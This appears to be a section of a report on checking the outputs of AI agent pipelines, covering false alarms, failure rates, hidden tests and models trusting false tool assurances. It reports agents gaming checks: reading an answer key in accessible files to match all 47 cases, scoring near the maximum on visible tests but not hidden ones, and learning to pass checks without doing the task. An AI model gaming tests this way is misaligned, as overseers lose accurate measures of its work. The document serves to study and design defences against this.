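An agent's rules appear both in the instructions it reads and in the program that enforces them, and the two can become inconsistent. Wahi's instructions allowed up to four edits and three new examples at a time, but the program rejected anything above two edits or one example, so an agent could follow its instructions and still have its work rejected. Generating both from one file would prevent this.

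Someone also has to notice problems that no rule covers. In Bąba and Chudziak's schema, most fields had a fixed list of permitted values, and the model always kept to those lists. The argument type was a free-text field with only an informal request to use a standard set of names, and the model entered something outside that set in 24 of the 112 graphs. The validator had no list to check these entries against, so it accepted them all.

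### False alarms and failure rates

Suppose a pipeline handles 10,000 outputs a day, of which 1% are fabricated, and a check catches 30% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 129 flags a day, and 99 of them are false alarms. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes more than 21 hours of work a day, most of it spent on sound outputs. Reviewers may well start to dismiss flags without reading them.

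If flags go back to the agent first, fewer need later review. Among 300 numbers that agents had written, Nguyen and Bagci's check flagged 24 of the 193 correct ones, twice the number of errors it caught. In 14 of those 24 cases, the agent had left out the recipe, given up on it or used a written note instead of data, and an agent can fix these problems itself. But an agent may also change a number that was right, as happened after the audit.

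The share of outputs that fail is worth recording even when nobody can examine every failure. If fabrication in the example rose from 1% to 10%, the failure rate would triple, from 1.3% to 3.9%. A sudden jump may follow a new model, a broken tool or a change to the prompt, and recording which rule each output failed helps find the cause.

A falling rate is much harder to interpret. Starting from 10% fabrication, the failure rate might drop from 3.9% for two quite different reasons:

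| Change | Failure rate | Fabricated among passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication falls from 10% to 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| The catch rate falls from 30% to 3% | 1.2% | 9.8% |

The failure rates look almost the same in both cases, although the model has become honest in the first and better at passing the checks in the second. Reviewers can tell the cases apart only by examining outputs that passed. In a random sample of 100 such outputs, reviewers who can recognise fabrications would find about one in the first case and ten in the second.

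A rate of zero may also mean that the check has stopped running. In early versions of Nguyen and Bagci's system, the checker did nothing if it ran out of time, looked in the wrong place if the agent changed folders, and missed edits that the agent made through the command line, and each of these faults looked like a pass. In Wahi's system, a program replaced unreadable scores with a default of 3 out of 5. The default happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings were, so the pipeline chose a set of instructions that no longer contained any of the scoring guide. Occasionally running a known bad output through the pipeline would reveal many such faults.

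### Keeping some checks from the model

An agent that can see a test may work towards the test instead of the task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) distinguishes a visible set of tests, which a coding agent can use while it works, from a hidden set based on the same requirements. If the agent's program does much better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, the visible score overstates how well the program works. *SpecBench* (2026) found such gaps across several coding agents, whose scores were mostly close to the maximum on the visible tests but varied widely on the hidden ones.

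Wahi also hides test cases that no honest agent can pass, much like the impossible tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. The idea came from a set of 47 contract reviews in which the answer key for one case mistakenly treated an ordinary full stop as a serious breach. Agents matched the key on all 47 cases, which they could only have done by reading it in files they could open. Without access to those files, the score fell to 68.1%.

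According to CMS's *Medicare NCCI Medically Unlikely Edits (MUEs)*, Medicare also keeps some of these limits confidential, though most are public.

A developer can hide which totals the program checks, but not the fact that a total should match its parts. Rejecting an output with a stated reason also reveals a rule, so a check stays hidden only if its results go to the developer and not to the model. Withholding those results means losing the stated reasons, which are a large part of what makes these checks useful. A sensible approach is to tell the agent every rule that helps it do the work properly and keep a separate set hidden for measurement. If outputs pass the public rules much more often than similar hidden ones, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the public rules without learning to do the task.

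### When a pass is read as approval

Later stages of a pipeline may examine an output less closely because it passed an earlier check. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured a closely related effect in models that search computer code for security flaws. The models received notes from an analysis program, including false assurances that a safety check was present in the code and false alarms that one was missing.

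False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that the models found by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it had left false assurances undisputed mostly because it hadn't checked them. The pattern was common but not universal among the 11 model set-ups tested.

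Telling the models to be more careful did not reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of programs, but the gain on a second set was small enough to be chance. Removing the assurances did not help either. A separate step that checked every note and listed the refuted ones worked better. It raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% on new programs, but a second model gained only half as much, which could have been chance.

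These assurances were false. A pass from an impossibility check is usually true, but it covers only what the check tested, and a model or a person may misread "passed" as "correct". To prevent this, CMS warns providers that it may still review a claim that stays within the limits. A pipeline can similarly list what it tested. For the corrected survey, it could report "dates, totals and ISBN consistent; responses not checked" rather than "verified", which suggests that nothing is left to do. A reviewer would then know to start with the responses.
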